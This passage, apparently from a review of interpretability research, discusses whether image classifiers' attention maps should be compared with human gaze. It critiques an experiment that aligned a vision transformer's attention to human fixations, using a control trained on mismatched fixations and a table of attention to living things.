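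More accurate classifiers don't reliably have more human-like maps either. Das and colleagues found slightly more human-like attention in the more accurate of their two kinds of network, but Christian and colleagues cite later work by Fel and colleagues in which attribution maps became less human-like as accuracy improved.

Any map that is supposed to explain a classifier therefore has to be tested for faithfulness before it is compared with gaze. Once interventions have shown that the map is faithful, the comparison can reveal how human-like the classifier is. Without that test, a low correlation with gaze may mean either that the map is wrong or that the classifier works differently from people.

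Knights's experiment does not resolve this ambiguity. He adjusted only the attention weights of a vision transformer so that its attention maps matched human fixations, and trained a control on the same fixation maps assigned to the wrong images. The control could learn the average layout of gaze, including its central bias, but not where people look in a particular image. The model trained on correctly matched maps predicted human fixations better than the control on all five scores, so it had learned more than the central bias.

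The control still developed part of the effect. The table shows how much more attention each model gave to living things than to other objects.

| Source of the map | Extra attention to living things |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.021 |
| Trained on mismatched fixations | 0.025 |
| Trained on matching fixations | 0.029 |
| People | 0.077 |

About half of the increase appeared even when images were not paired with their correct fixations. Knights also found that accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same, and presents this as a benefit with no drawback. But unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier now relies on more human-like evidence or whether its attention maps changed while the evidence behind its answers stayed much the same. Covering the regions that gained attention and comparing how much the class score drops in the original and adjusted models could help distinguish these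 explanations.
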